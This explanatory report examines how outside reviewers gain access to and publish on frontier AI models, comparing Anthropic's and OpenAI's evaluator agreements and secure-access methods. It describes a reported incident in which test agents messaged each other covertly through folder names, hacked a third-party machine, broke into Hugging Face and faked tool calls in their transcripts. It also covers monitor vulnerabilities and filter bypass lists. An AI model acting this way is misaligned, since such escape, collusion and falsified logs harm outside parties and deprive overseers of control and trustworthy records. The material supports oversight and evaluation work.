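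With **redaction that the reviewer may disclose and dispute**, Calder can make the same cuts, but the reviewer can publish that Calder removed the failure rate, that readers cannot judge the severity without it, and that the reviewer saw no security reason for the cut. The public still doesn't get the number, but Calder has to explain why it removed it, which hurts Calder if customers or journalists are paying attention. The right has little effect if the reviewer is too worried about being invited back to use it.

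Agreements don't always fit one grade. For its September 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, METR let Anthropic review and edit the summary but approved the final text itself, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. For METR's Frontier Risk Report, the four developers approved what METR could disclose of their non-public information.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for in October 2026

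In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. In mid-October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what embedded reviewers could publish. The sources said the companies wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October.

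According to these sources, the companies feared that reviewers working inside their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. One source said the parties were discussing whether the developer's employees should watch the reviewers work, and whether reviewers embedded at one developer should have to stay away from other developers while they were there. Another person, who knew about earlier dealings with the companies, said the facts a company most wants to keep from rivals can be the same facts a reviewer needs to judge the risk, so the two sides end up arguing over redactions.

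Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and chose what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got used to working together. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

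These replies contradict the report less than they seem to. Anthropic denied only that the description applied to all its discussions, and a right to approve newcomers' reports is a form of editorial control. OpenAI's reply is hard to reconcile with the excerpts from its own contracts, or with the approval it had required for METR's GPT-5.6 Sol post less than four months earlier. Either OpenAI's practice had changed since June or the "standard practice" did not apply to everyone.

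The account rests on anonymous sources, and only one of them described a shift in Anthropic's talks with some evaluators by 8 October. But Anthropic's announcement a week later fits that description well.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR and its three tiers

METR published its own conditions on 14 October, proposing that developers allow private interviews with staff, let reviewers publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work with what it called employee-like access.

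According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, meaning the risks of a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It withholds the architecture because METR may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when a question requires them.

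METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can demand redactions only within narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing what the passage contained. According to NDTV, METR said its report would openly describe the scope, access and other limitations of the work.

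These are the strongest publication terms either company has announced. The word "practices" matters because it allows a reviewer to report whether the company follows its own rules. The terms still allow cuts as large as those in METR's November assessment, but METR was free to tell readers about those cuts.

Other reviewers get less. Reuters describes three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

- Tier 1 reviewers carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
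- Tier 2 reviewers receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
- Tier 3 reviewers have employee-like access and similar publication rights to tier 2. METR is in this tier.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in tier 1. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

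A trial period is a sensible way to limit what new reviewers may see, but it makes less sense as a limit on what they publish. Tier 1 reviewers are the ones who need approval to publish, even though they see the fewest secrets and so have the fewest to leak. Biological weapons are a special case because a careless sentence could do harm, but a right to redact would deal with that too. Requiring approval also gives reviewers a reason to please Anthropic, which decides who moves up a tier.

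Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because outsiders cannot understand the risks as well as the bank does. It admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator and can't be removed by the bank, whereas Anthropic invited METR and can decline to do so again.

### OpenAI's four agreements

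On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced embedded assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. OpenAI, quoted by ITPro, says that depending on the assessment, the assessors may be given source code, training data, monitoring systems, documentation, checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and conversations with the researchers responsible.

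Apollo's agreement has the most detailed public terms. Apollo will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. It will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. It will publish two reports, and both will include the questions Apollo could not assess.

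The announcement, which thezvi quotes at length, lets OpenAI request redaction of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This restriction is hard to enforce because a developer that dislikes a finding can usually find something confidential in the same paragraph, and no outsider can check the motive. Apollo Research's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them is more valuable than this restriction. Apollo calls this kind of right "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. It clearly improves on OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, which made even the terms of the agreement confidential.

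Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish something just because OpenAI staff said it in conversation. If an engineer mentioned to an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system had stopped working for a week, for example, Apollo would have to either establish this independently, perhaps from logs, or get a formal attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

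This rule is defensible because engineers misremember things, and a casual remark is poor evidence for a public accusation. Staff may also talk more freely if they don't expect to be quoted in a report. However, OpenAI largely controls both ways of getting the fact published, because it decides which records Apollo sees and whether to attest. If OpenAI refuses to attest, the public learns that something went unconfirmed, but may not be able to tell whether it was a trivial glitch or a serious failure.

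The engineer also has to be on an approved list. According to Boise State Public Radio, if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. An employee therefore cannot use this review to raise a concern without the company knowing. In October, by contrast, METR proposed private interviews.

METR's agreement with OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run and will see sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

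Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Transluce cannot make public its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations also plan a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include the information a reviewer of a release would want first, which is how test results affect release decisions.

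Goodfire will analyse model internals to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Such work could well make the models safer, but a supplier that helps build a product is in a poor position to judge that product for the public.

### Whether this is "employee-like access"

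Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised the agreements' limits on access. In an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, she said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She wants reviewers to interview staff because staff can point out what the reviewers are missing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) had argued that meaningful testing requires "employee-equivalent access". Apollo then accepted much less, and called the result a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations.

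Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had promised them far more. OpenAI dismissed him and two other researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. All three say the new structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. They have a grievance, but they were also closely involved in the Hugging Face inquiry and know how OpenAI deals with outsiders.

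OpenAI defends its approach by citing the lack of any agreed standard and by arguing that it prioritised depth of access. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to the sensitive tools and models most important for checking key safety claims. OpenAI also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and can seek statements about things they learn informally. It presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and, as thezvi points out, did not mention Altman's pledge when doing so.

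Ahmad's argument has some force, because the claim being tested should determine what a reviewer can access. It works for Apollo's claim about training, where the evidence is mostly data and checkpoints. It is weaker for the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Employees who noticed an attempt would probably have discussed it on Slack, so without those messages Apollo may only be able to conclude that it found no attempts in the records it saw. thezvi also notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Limiting access to what those assessments need therefore leaves out a question that Altman's promise would have covered.

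### Conflicts of interest

By Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

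Accenture is large enough that it is unlikely to need Anthropic's evaluation fee to survive, so it may pass the test of dependence, but it still has a valuable relationship with Anthropic to protect. In September a group of evaluators published an open letter of minimum conditions, which more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They call for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide, they also argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report.

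The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but readers of its findings from examining OpenAI should still know that OpenAI was interested in buying it.

Rules against working for two developers are meant to prevent leaks between rivals rather than leniency towards one of them. Banning whole organisations from doing so would have drawbacks. Few groups can do this work, and one that sees several developers can notice when a practice that seems normal at one is unusually lax compared with the others. A reviewer with only one client also depends more heavily on that client. Anthropic's agreement with METR is less drastic. The six people inside cannot share their work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.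 A month after announcing it, METR also had an agreement with OpenAI.

OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A cool-off period makes a person wait before taking work that could conflict with their last job, such as reviewing a competitor. This protects secrets while leaving their organisation free to send somebody else. The length matters because a specialist who has to wait a year after a six-week review may decline the review.

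### What a duty to be audited would change

Most of the terms above come from private bargaining. The White House Accord is one page long and doesn't specify how independent reviews should work. Some experts told Reuters that without agreed standards and legislation, the companies could dictate how outsiders examine them.

Goyal and colleagues point to recent laws on audits and related assessments in New York City, California and the European Union, and to proposed US federal legislation that would require audits of frontier AI companies. What such laws cover depends on how they define their terms. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but it defines these narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test, and it did not trigger the duty to report.

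A law that only requires developers to undergo audits would still let them seek out a lenient auditor or drop a strict one the following year. A law meant to keep auditors independent also has to cover who appoints the auditor, what other business the auditor and developer may do together, who can end the appointment, and who receives the full report.

### The arrangements compared

The table's redaction entries for METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI give the general practice that OpenAI described to Reuters in October. The payment entries for Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire reflect OpenAI's 2025 policy of offering to pay all assessors, some of whom decline.

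| Arrangement | Access | Payer | Publication right | Right to disclose redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | What the test requires, under a non-disclosure agreement | OpenAI, unless the reviewer declines | Full approval | None in the excerpts |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Two versions of the model, with raw reasoning | METR takes no payment | Full approval | METR disclosed the approval requirement |
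| Anthropic, tier 1 (SecureBio) | One chapter of a risk report | Nonprofits' own funds, under Anthropic's September plan | Full approval | Announced only for tiers 2 and 3 |
| Anthropic, tier 2 | More information than tier 1 | Varies by reviewer | Redaction only | Yes, and may dispute them |
| Anthropic, tier 3 (METR) | Employee-like, without customer data, privileged material or architecture | METR takes no payment | Redaction only, in categories fixed in advance | Yes, and may dispute them |
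| Anthropic and Faculty | Still under discussion in October | Anthropic | More limited than METR's | Still under discussion in October |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, training records and approved staff, for four months | OpenAI's offer | Redaction only, with a separate rule for staff conversations | Yes, and may explain their effect |
| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | METR takes no payment | Redaction only | Yes, for major redactions |
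| OpenAI and Transluce | Selected models, alignment tests and approved staff, for six weeks | OpenAI's offer | Redaction only, and no public results on internal-only models | Yes, for major redactions |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals during training | OpenAI's offer | Redaction only; main audience is OpenAI's staff | Yes, for major redactions |

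## Running the review in a controlled environment

Once Calder and its reviewer have signed an agreement, they need a controlled environment where the reviewer can read the list of working bypasses but can't take it away. The environment also has to run a version of Calder 5 that doesn't refuse requests and may be able to break into real networks, without letting the model get out.

### Setting up the workspace

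Calder and the reviewer could proceed like this:

1. They list by name everyone who may take part, and what each person may see. The reviewer might send five people and let only two of them open the bypass list.
2. Calder issues the laptops. It can disable the ports and outside connections on a machine it owns, and wipe the machine afterwards.
3. They choose a room or a remote workspace. In a remote workspace the reviewer sees a desktop that runs on Calder's servers, so the files never reach the reviewer's own computer. Nothing stops the reviewer from photographing the screen, though, so the bypass list belongs in a room.
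4. Calder gives each person a separate login that opens only the agreed systems and expires on a fixed date. The system logs who opened what, and when.
5. They agree that notes stay on Calder's machines, in a folder that Calder's staff don't read. Notes on a bypass can be as dangerous as the bypass.
6. When the reviewer wants to take something out, a named person at Calder checks it for exploit detail and secrets within a fixed time, and gives a reason for anything held back.
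7. At the end the reviewer returns the devices and documents, and Calder closes the accounts. Calder keeps a sealed copy of the notes and data in case somebody needs to check the work later.

Much of this is ordinary computer security. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, recommends session logs, physical security keys, credentials that expire automatically and a checklist for closing accounts.

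Logs are a problem for the reviewer because they show the developer what the reviewer is testing. If the reviewer tries forty variations on one phrasing in an afternoon, Calder could block that phrasing overnight without blocking similar ones. The simplest protection is to freeze the version under review and let only Calder's security staff read the logs, so that the team arguing for release doesn't see them.

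### Clean rooms and clean teams

Companies that plan to merge have a similar problem. The buyer needs the seller's prices, costs and customer contracts to value the business. But if the two compete, competition law restricts what they can share before the deal closes, and the deal may fall through.

Companies planning a merger usually set up a *clean team*, a small group allowed to read the sensitive documents. It often consists of outside lawyers and consultants, sometimes with a few of the buyer's staff who have no part in pricing or sales. The team works in a *clean room*, now usually an online document store with restricted access. The buyer's managers see only the team's summary, such as an estimate that merging the warehouses would save $40 million to $50 million a year. Lawyers first check that nobody can work out an individual price from the summary. If the deal falls through, team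 members may have to stay out of certain commercial jobs for a while.

Developers can copy the separation of people fairly directly, as Anthropic did when it barred the six METR employees in its offices from sharing their work with METR colleagues. The incentives are harder to copy. A clean team works for the buyer, who loses money if the team misses something and can abandon the deal if the seller hides too much. The public can't opt out of an AI release in the same way. A buyer can also send the clean team back with another question, while most readers of a public safety review have only the published text.

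### Which access brings which risk

Hurel and colleagues drew up an access–risk matrix to help developers choose security measures that fit the access they are giving. They consulted 39 experts, including people from AI companies and evaluation groups, and Google supported the project. The matrix covers closed models and sets eight kinds of access against eight risks:

- theft of the model
- capability reconstruction, which means learning enough about how the developer built a model to build a similar one
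- tampering with the model
- jailbreaks, which get round its safeguards
- weaponisation, the use of its abilities to do harm
- accidental exposure of sensitive information
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after the review ends

A high rating means the attack would be much harder without that kind of access. A medium rating means the access helps the attacker but isn't the main route, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. The table lists the high ratings, along with countermeasures the paper suggests.

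| Kind of access | Risks rated high | Suggested measures |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading answers | Jailbreaks | Limited testing period, agreed procedure for reporting bypasses |
| Reading the model's internals | Theft, accidental exposure | Secure enclaves, no exports, software that detects leaks |
| Changing the model's internals | Tampering, jailbreaks, weaponisation, continuing access | Isolated fine-tuning, vetting of people, automatic expiry |
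| System settings and instructions | None | |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure | Separate compartments, approval only for those who need the data |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Secure handling, security training |
| Tools and outside connections | Continuing access | Automatic expiry, checks for dormant accounts |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, continuing access | Physical security keys, minimum privileges, automatic expiry |

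The case for keeping weights on the developer's premises is that a developer can cancel a login but can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. In one of the paper's examples, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023 without restricting access to the underlying files, and the whole model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

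Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and expect people to adapt them to each case. Calder should raise the rating for its list of bypasses. The list counts as test results, which the paper places among the least risky kinds of access overall, with only a medium rating for jailbreaks, but a list of bypasses that still work may be the most dangerous document in the review.

The paper also has gaps. It calls the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest form of access, largely because an intruder could tamper with the model, but its table of security measures has no entry for tampering. The closest measure is isolated fine-tuning, which the table lists under jailbreaks. The matrix gives no rating for stolen credentials under tools and outside connections, though that access includes login tokens and an earlier table lists this risk.

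The larger omission is deliberate: Hurel and colleagues mention that a model may itself misbehave, but they analyze only what people do with access. Within two months of the paper's publication in May 2026, the behavior of OpenAI's agents had shown why a reviewer needs to plan for what the model does as well as what people do.

### Working on site with an escort

OpenAI's summer pilot used tight physical controls. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, where they worked on OpenAI devices that "never left the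 premises".

The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes. The researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it, so members of the public reading about it in October were learning about an older version.

OpenAI received a private 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and The Straits Times reports that the two groups could not independently disclose those redactions, although they could in some earlier evaluations. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report, adds that the pilot was never meant to give the public full transparency about the system.

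It's reasonable to keep a detailed account of a monitoring system's vulnerabilities private, because both people and models could use it to avoid detection. The ban on disclosing redactions is harder to justify. Disclosing that OpenAI had redacted the number of vulnerabilities, for instance, would not help anyone exploit them.

A developer can protect its secrets with escorts and locked-down laptops without imposing such strict publication terms. During some of the same weeks, METR and Redwood researchers were also at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They too worked on the premises and accepted redactions, but their long published report marks many of the places where OpenAI cut something.

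### Putting questions to hidden data

Some data is too private for a reviewer to read, even under escort. The reviewer can instead submit a question, and the developer's system runs it over the raw records and returns only the answer. Anthropic piloted this kind of access in August 2026 on about 250,000 conversations. Conversations are valuable evidence of how people use a model, but they also contain many things people wouldn't want a stranger to read.

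Suppose Calder has 250,000 conversations and the reviewer asks how often its model supplied working exploit code. A program has to label each conversation, and it will make mistakes. If it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it produces about 250 false alarms. If there are also ten real cases and it catches them all, it flags about 260 conversations, 96% of which are harmless. A reviewer who could read all 260 might sort them out in a day or two, but one who sees only the total might conclude that the model supplied exploit code 26 times as often as it did.

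The reviewer can partly check the accuracy of a program that flags conversations by planting test cases. If the reviewer adds 100 known cases of exploit code and the program finds 80, it probably misses about a fifth of similar real ones. Planting harmless conversations would give the rate of false alarms. Both estimates depend on how closely the planted conversations resemble the real ones, so it also helps if one vetted person can read a small sample of what the program flagged.

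Answers can leak private information too. Someone who asks for a count over all users, and then over all users except one, can subtract the second count from the first to learn about that person. *Differential privacy*, which Hurel and colleagues list as a protection for data, blocks this by adding random noise to each answer. In a common version, where each person can change a count by at most one, the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy but adds more noise, with a standard deviation of about 14 when ε is 0.1.

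Noise of that size makes no practical difference to a count of 25,000, but it can swamp a count of ten. Question-only access is therefore better for learning what is common than for finding the rare disasters that safety reviewers are often looking for.

The Hugging Face investigators used informal versions of this method. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents had exchanged messages through a software store at OpenAI that contained about 20 million entries. METR received the 1.2 million entries that began with the agents' usual prefix, and worked with an OpenAI researcher to confirm that the other 18.8 million did not look like deliberate messages. METR also asked OpenAI to look up the exact times of 20 actions, so that it could test its own method of estimating times for the rest. This request is a good model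 for other reviews because it took OpenAI little effort and let METR check a method it used throughout the report.

### Sealed hardware

A reviewer may have test questions that the developer must not see in advance, and the developer has model weights that the reviewer must not copy. A *secure enclave*, also called a trusted execution environment, lets the reviewer run the questions on the model without either side giving its material to the other.

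An enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so even the computer's owner has great difficulty reading it. Before the test, both sides agree on the program that will run. The chip computes a hash of the loaded program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs the hash with a key built into the hardware. Each side checks the signature and the hash, then sends its encrypted material into the enclave. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed output, such as a score. Engineers call the signed hash an attestation, but unlike a developer's attestation, it requires the reader to trust the chip and its manufacturer instead of the developer's word.

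Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype for *Attestable Audits* (2025) and ran typical audit benchmarks in it on Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download. The prototype showed that the method can work when developer and auditor don't trust each other, but reviewing an unreleased frontier model would involve far more hardware and a developer with secrets to protect.

A signed result can prove that a particular program tested a particular set of weights and produced a particular score, but not that customers will get the same weights. To prove that, the developer would also have to run the released model on hardware that signs its hash, so that outsiders could compare it with the hash of the tested weights. A signed result also doesn't show whether the test was any good, or whether the model behaved well because it recognised a test. The hardware's protection is also imperfect.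 Hurel and colleagues list side-channel attacks, in which an attacker deduces secrets from clues such as timing or power use, among the risks of access to computing infrastructure.

For Calder, an enclave would suit the blocking claim, where the reviewer sends 3,000 fixed requests and wants a count. It would be nearly useless for the patching claim, because checking that claim requires reading records and asking staff what happened.

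### Keeping the model in

To find out what a model can do, testers remove its safeguards, give it tools and ask it to attack a target they built. They have to make sure that it attacks only that target.

OpenAI failed to isolate its agents from one another during a test in July 2026. METR reports that the company launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Some of them later attacked Hugging Face. Most of those ran on an internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose anti-hacking filters OpenAI had switched off for the test. All the agents needed to install software, and they got it from the same package store, Artifactory, which wasn't designed to keep its users apart. An agent could create a folder there and the others could read its name, so the agents used folder names to exchange messages.

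The agents also used the store to reach the internet. They got a better connection by hacking into a machine rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed online, and on 11 July ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers. They went through a service that OpenAI had left open because the tasks needed it, so they didn't have to breach the test environment's outer boundary in a single step.

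Problems had appeared earlier. OpenAI told METR that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June, and has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. Anthropic also disclosed in July that misconfigured evaluation environments had let models under test reach real organisations' systems. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their tests, and reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to solve the problem.

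To avoid a similar failure in its test on a simulated network, Calder should give each copy of the model its own store of approved software, with no route to the internet or to the other copies. Someone should check beforehand that the tasks are possible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the required way, and METR found that agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. Calder and the reviewer also need to agree who watches the test overnight, who can stop it, and who phones the victim if the model gets out.

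Containment protects the evidence as well as the outside world. Some agents broke out of their containers and learned to fake tool calls, so the transcript recorded one command while the machine ran another. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts. These cases were small tests and easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. Reviewers should therefore insist that the system write its logs somewhere the model can't reach.

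METR could not query the research model because OpenAI had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" it after the break-in. Shutting off access was a sensible first response to a model attacking another company, but OpenAI could have kept a copy in an isolated environment for supervised experiments.

### What the restrictions cost

The Hugging Face investigation is also the best public record of how working conditions affect a review, because METR described its own difficulties at length.

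An employee may hesitate to criticise a manager while an escort from the company listens. There is no good public evidence on how often this happens. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and called them forthcoming, but it asked about the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI's own decisions were mostly out of scope. People may well talk less freely about a launch that their boss approved, so Calder's reviewer should interview the staff who handle bypasses, with no escort present.

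OpenAI and METR originally planned two days on the premises. The investigators started on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200, but didn't get the full message board until late on the last day. In their first draft, they told OpenAI that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

On its second visit, METR checked how many transcripts were missing by using the message board, which was recorded separately. It picked 100 messages at random and searched its transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR had transcripts from the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited METR back for a third visit and provided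 about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR estimates that these and the earlier transcripts together covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The additional data changed the findings. METR learned only on its third visit that agents had managed to fake parts of their transcripts. It also discovered that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that organised much of the work. The public account would have been much poorer if the investigation had ended after two days as planned. OpenAI deserves credit for extending it, but a less cooperative company could have kept to the schedule, and METR would have had no way to insist on more time.

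The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 8,000 days to read them all. METR therefore used AI agents for most of the analysis, with roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. OpenAI also raised METR's limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, because so much analysis would have been difficult to finish in six days under the original limit.

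The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that METR didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's submission of malicious code to Hugging Face without making clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. METR didn't catch any analyst lying, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

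It would have been better to repeat some of the analysis with a model from another developer. Confidentiality makes this difficult, because the transcripts would have to go to a competitor's servers. A reviewer could instead install a model with downloadable weights on machines inside the controlled environment. This model might be less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would be less likely to make the same mistakes.

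METR finished its drafts outside OpenAI's offices and could not go back to the transcripts. Its report quotes one agent's reasoning about a false alarm, but METR had lost track of which agent it was. The report also describes an agent agreeing to an experiment that would ruin its own task, but METR could not establish whether the agent went through with it. These gaps are minor in a long report, but in a review for a release decision, a similar gap could concern the one test result that matters. The reviewer should therefore book a last day on site to check the finished draft against the evidence, line by line.

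Outsiders can't repeat the work either, since OpenAI holds the transcripts and the model. Before the investigation, METR had set out what a thorough inquiry into such an incident would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the ability to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. METR got the interviews and most of the transcripts, but couldn't run the main model or examine how the behaviour arose in training. It also recognised that narrower first investigations can get basic facts to the public sooner, and its own investigation fits that description.

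METR and OpenAI sent the report back and forth from 1 to 24 August, and METR published it on 26 August, at the same time as OpenAI published its own account. The private version contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. METR also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

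A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that OpenAI had too much editorial control for the report to be called independent. The commenter is right that readers can't tell corrections from softening, because only METR, Redwood and OpenAI have the drafts they would need to compare. But the conclusion is too strong, because the published text includes plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, and the company's comments came with data that made the report more accurate. To make the edits checkable, Calder's reviewer could lodge a dated copy of its first draft with an outsider whom both sides trust to read the secrets.

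## Challenging the developer's case for release

Once the workspace is ready, Calder's reviewer can start looking for mistakes in the release case. The order of work matters because many of the faults a reviewer could find in a long document of test results have no bearing on whether Calder should release the model.

### From the first reading to the final objection

The reviewer should read the whole unredacted case before running any tests, because a passage Calder plans to cut from the public version may contain an assumption that the rest of the case depends on.

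Reviewers next need to identify the claims on which the release decision depends. One way is to suppose that each claim is false and ask whether Calder would still release the model. Calder would have to reconsider if the filter let through material it was meant to block, but not if Calder 5 were slightly worse at French than Calder says.

The reviewer should also look for what the case leaves out. Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026, overlooked the platforms on which contractors chat with its models and rate the answers, where the filters against bioweapons requests were off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic later raised its rating of what the risk had been in February from "very low" to "low". Someone who checked every sentence of the original argument could easily have missed the omission.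 Calder's reviewer should therefore ask for a list of every place where the model runs without its filters.

The reviewer requests attestations for premises that no outsider could test in a few weeks, such as the premise that nobody trained the model to hide an ability. Each attestation should be narrow enough that someone could show it was false. A developer could easily agree that "there are no known problems with the safeguards", so a more useful attestation would be "no bypass reported since 1 March still works", which can be compared with the bypass record.

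The reviewer then checks the attestations against documents and in private interviews, preferably with people who haven't seen the company's answers. Whatever fails the check goes into a log, along with its severity, the evidence for it and what would settle it. Calder replies in writing, and the reviewer withdraws, regrades or keeps each objection. Here is how part of the log might look:

| Objection | First grade | Calder's answer | Final grade |
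|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 3,000 exploit requests got past the filter | Critical | Retrains the filter; the reviewer sends 3,000 new requests and none succeeds | Resolved for ordinary misuse |
| Calder stopped each simulated network attack after two hours | Significant | Allows 20 hours; the model gets further but never finishes | Minor |
| The bypass record omits reports sent to customer support | Significant | Adds 14 reports, two of which describe bypasses that still work | Critical |

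The original objections should stay on record even after Calder has answered them. If the reviewer deletes them, readers can't tell whether the case was sound from the start or an outsider had to repair it, and they may trust the developer's next case too much. The record also helps the reviewer show that they dropped an objection because of new evidence rather than pressure.

### The 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report

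METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best public examples of this procedure. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, including poisoning the training data of future models and interfering with decisions in major governments. It judged the risk very low, mainly because Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

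A small METR team received the draft on 20 August 2025 and could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. It also received a draft critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team. Other reviewers should ask for an equivalent critique, since internal critics usually know where an argument is weak.

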